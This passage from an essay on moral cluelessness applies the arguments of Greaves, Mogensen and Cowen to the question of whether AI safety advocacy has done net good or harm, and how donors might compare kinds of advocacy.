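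The usual reply is that unforeseeable effects cancel out in expectation. The bandit had no more reason to think that sparing the woman would produce a tyrant than that killing her would. In *Cluelessness* (2016), Hilary Greaves accepts this reply for what she calls simple cases, such as helping an old lady across the road. She thinks it fails in complex cases, where there are reasons to expect large effects in both directions and no clear way to weigh them. One of her examples is a charity that saves children from malaria. Saving them may change the size of future populations, and there are serious arguments both that this would be good and that it would be bad.

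AI safety advocacy looks like a complex case. Speeding up AI leaves less time to prepare, but it may also mean that dangerous AI arrives when there are fewer chips to run it on. A warning may lead to a law or to another company like Anthropic, and people who know the industry well disagree about whether Anthropic has been good for the world. These considerations point in different directions, but that alone doesn't mean they cancel out.

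Greaves suggests that a reasonable person in this position may have a range of probabilities instead of a single one. If the range for a recruitment programme runs from slightly reducing the chance of catastrophe to slightly increasing it, the programme's expected value has no definite sign. Andreas Mogensen argues in *Maximal Cluelessness* (2021) that people who have such ranges and care equally about everyone who will ever live may not be required to prefer giving to the Against Malaria Foundation over giving to the Make-A-Wish Foundation.

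A common answer is that people have to act anyway, so they should use their best guess. Christiano takes a similar view in his comments, repeatedly asking critics of safety research to write down a model and put numbers in it. This is good advice for estimating speed, where a guess of 3% can turn out to be wrong. It helps less with long-run effects, because two careful people can choose numbers with opposite signs and never find out which was closer.

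Tyler Cowen offers a different answer in *The Epistemic Problem Does Not Refute Consequentialism* (2006). He thinks uncertainty about the distant future can outweigh small benefits, but that a large and fairly certain benefit now is still a good reason to act. This reasoning would justify stopping a terrorist attack, but it gives little support to a fellowship, because the benefit from each graduate is neither large nor certain.

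Greaves has also discussed responding to cluelessness by looking for actions whose long-run effects are easier to predict. The standard candidate is reducing the risk of human extinction. Applying this to AI safety advocacy partly assumes the answer, because critics say advocacy has increased that risk. The approach works better for choosing between kinds of advocacy. A donor who can't tell whether the whole movement has been good may still be fairly confident that a retreat for ambitious programmers is more likely to produce another AI company than a program that trains auditors for a state government.

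The cluelessness argument doesn't help critics of the AI safety movement either, because anyone convinced by it can't say whether the movement has made the world safer or backfired overall. They could still say that the movement sped up AI, since that is a claim about when AI is developed.
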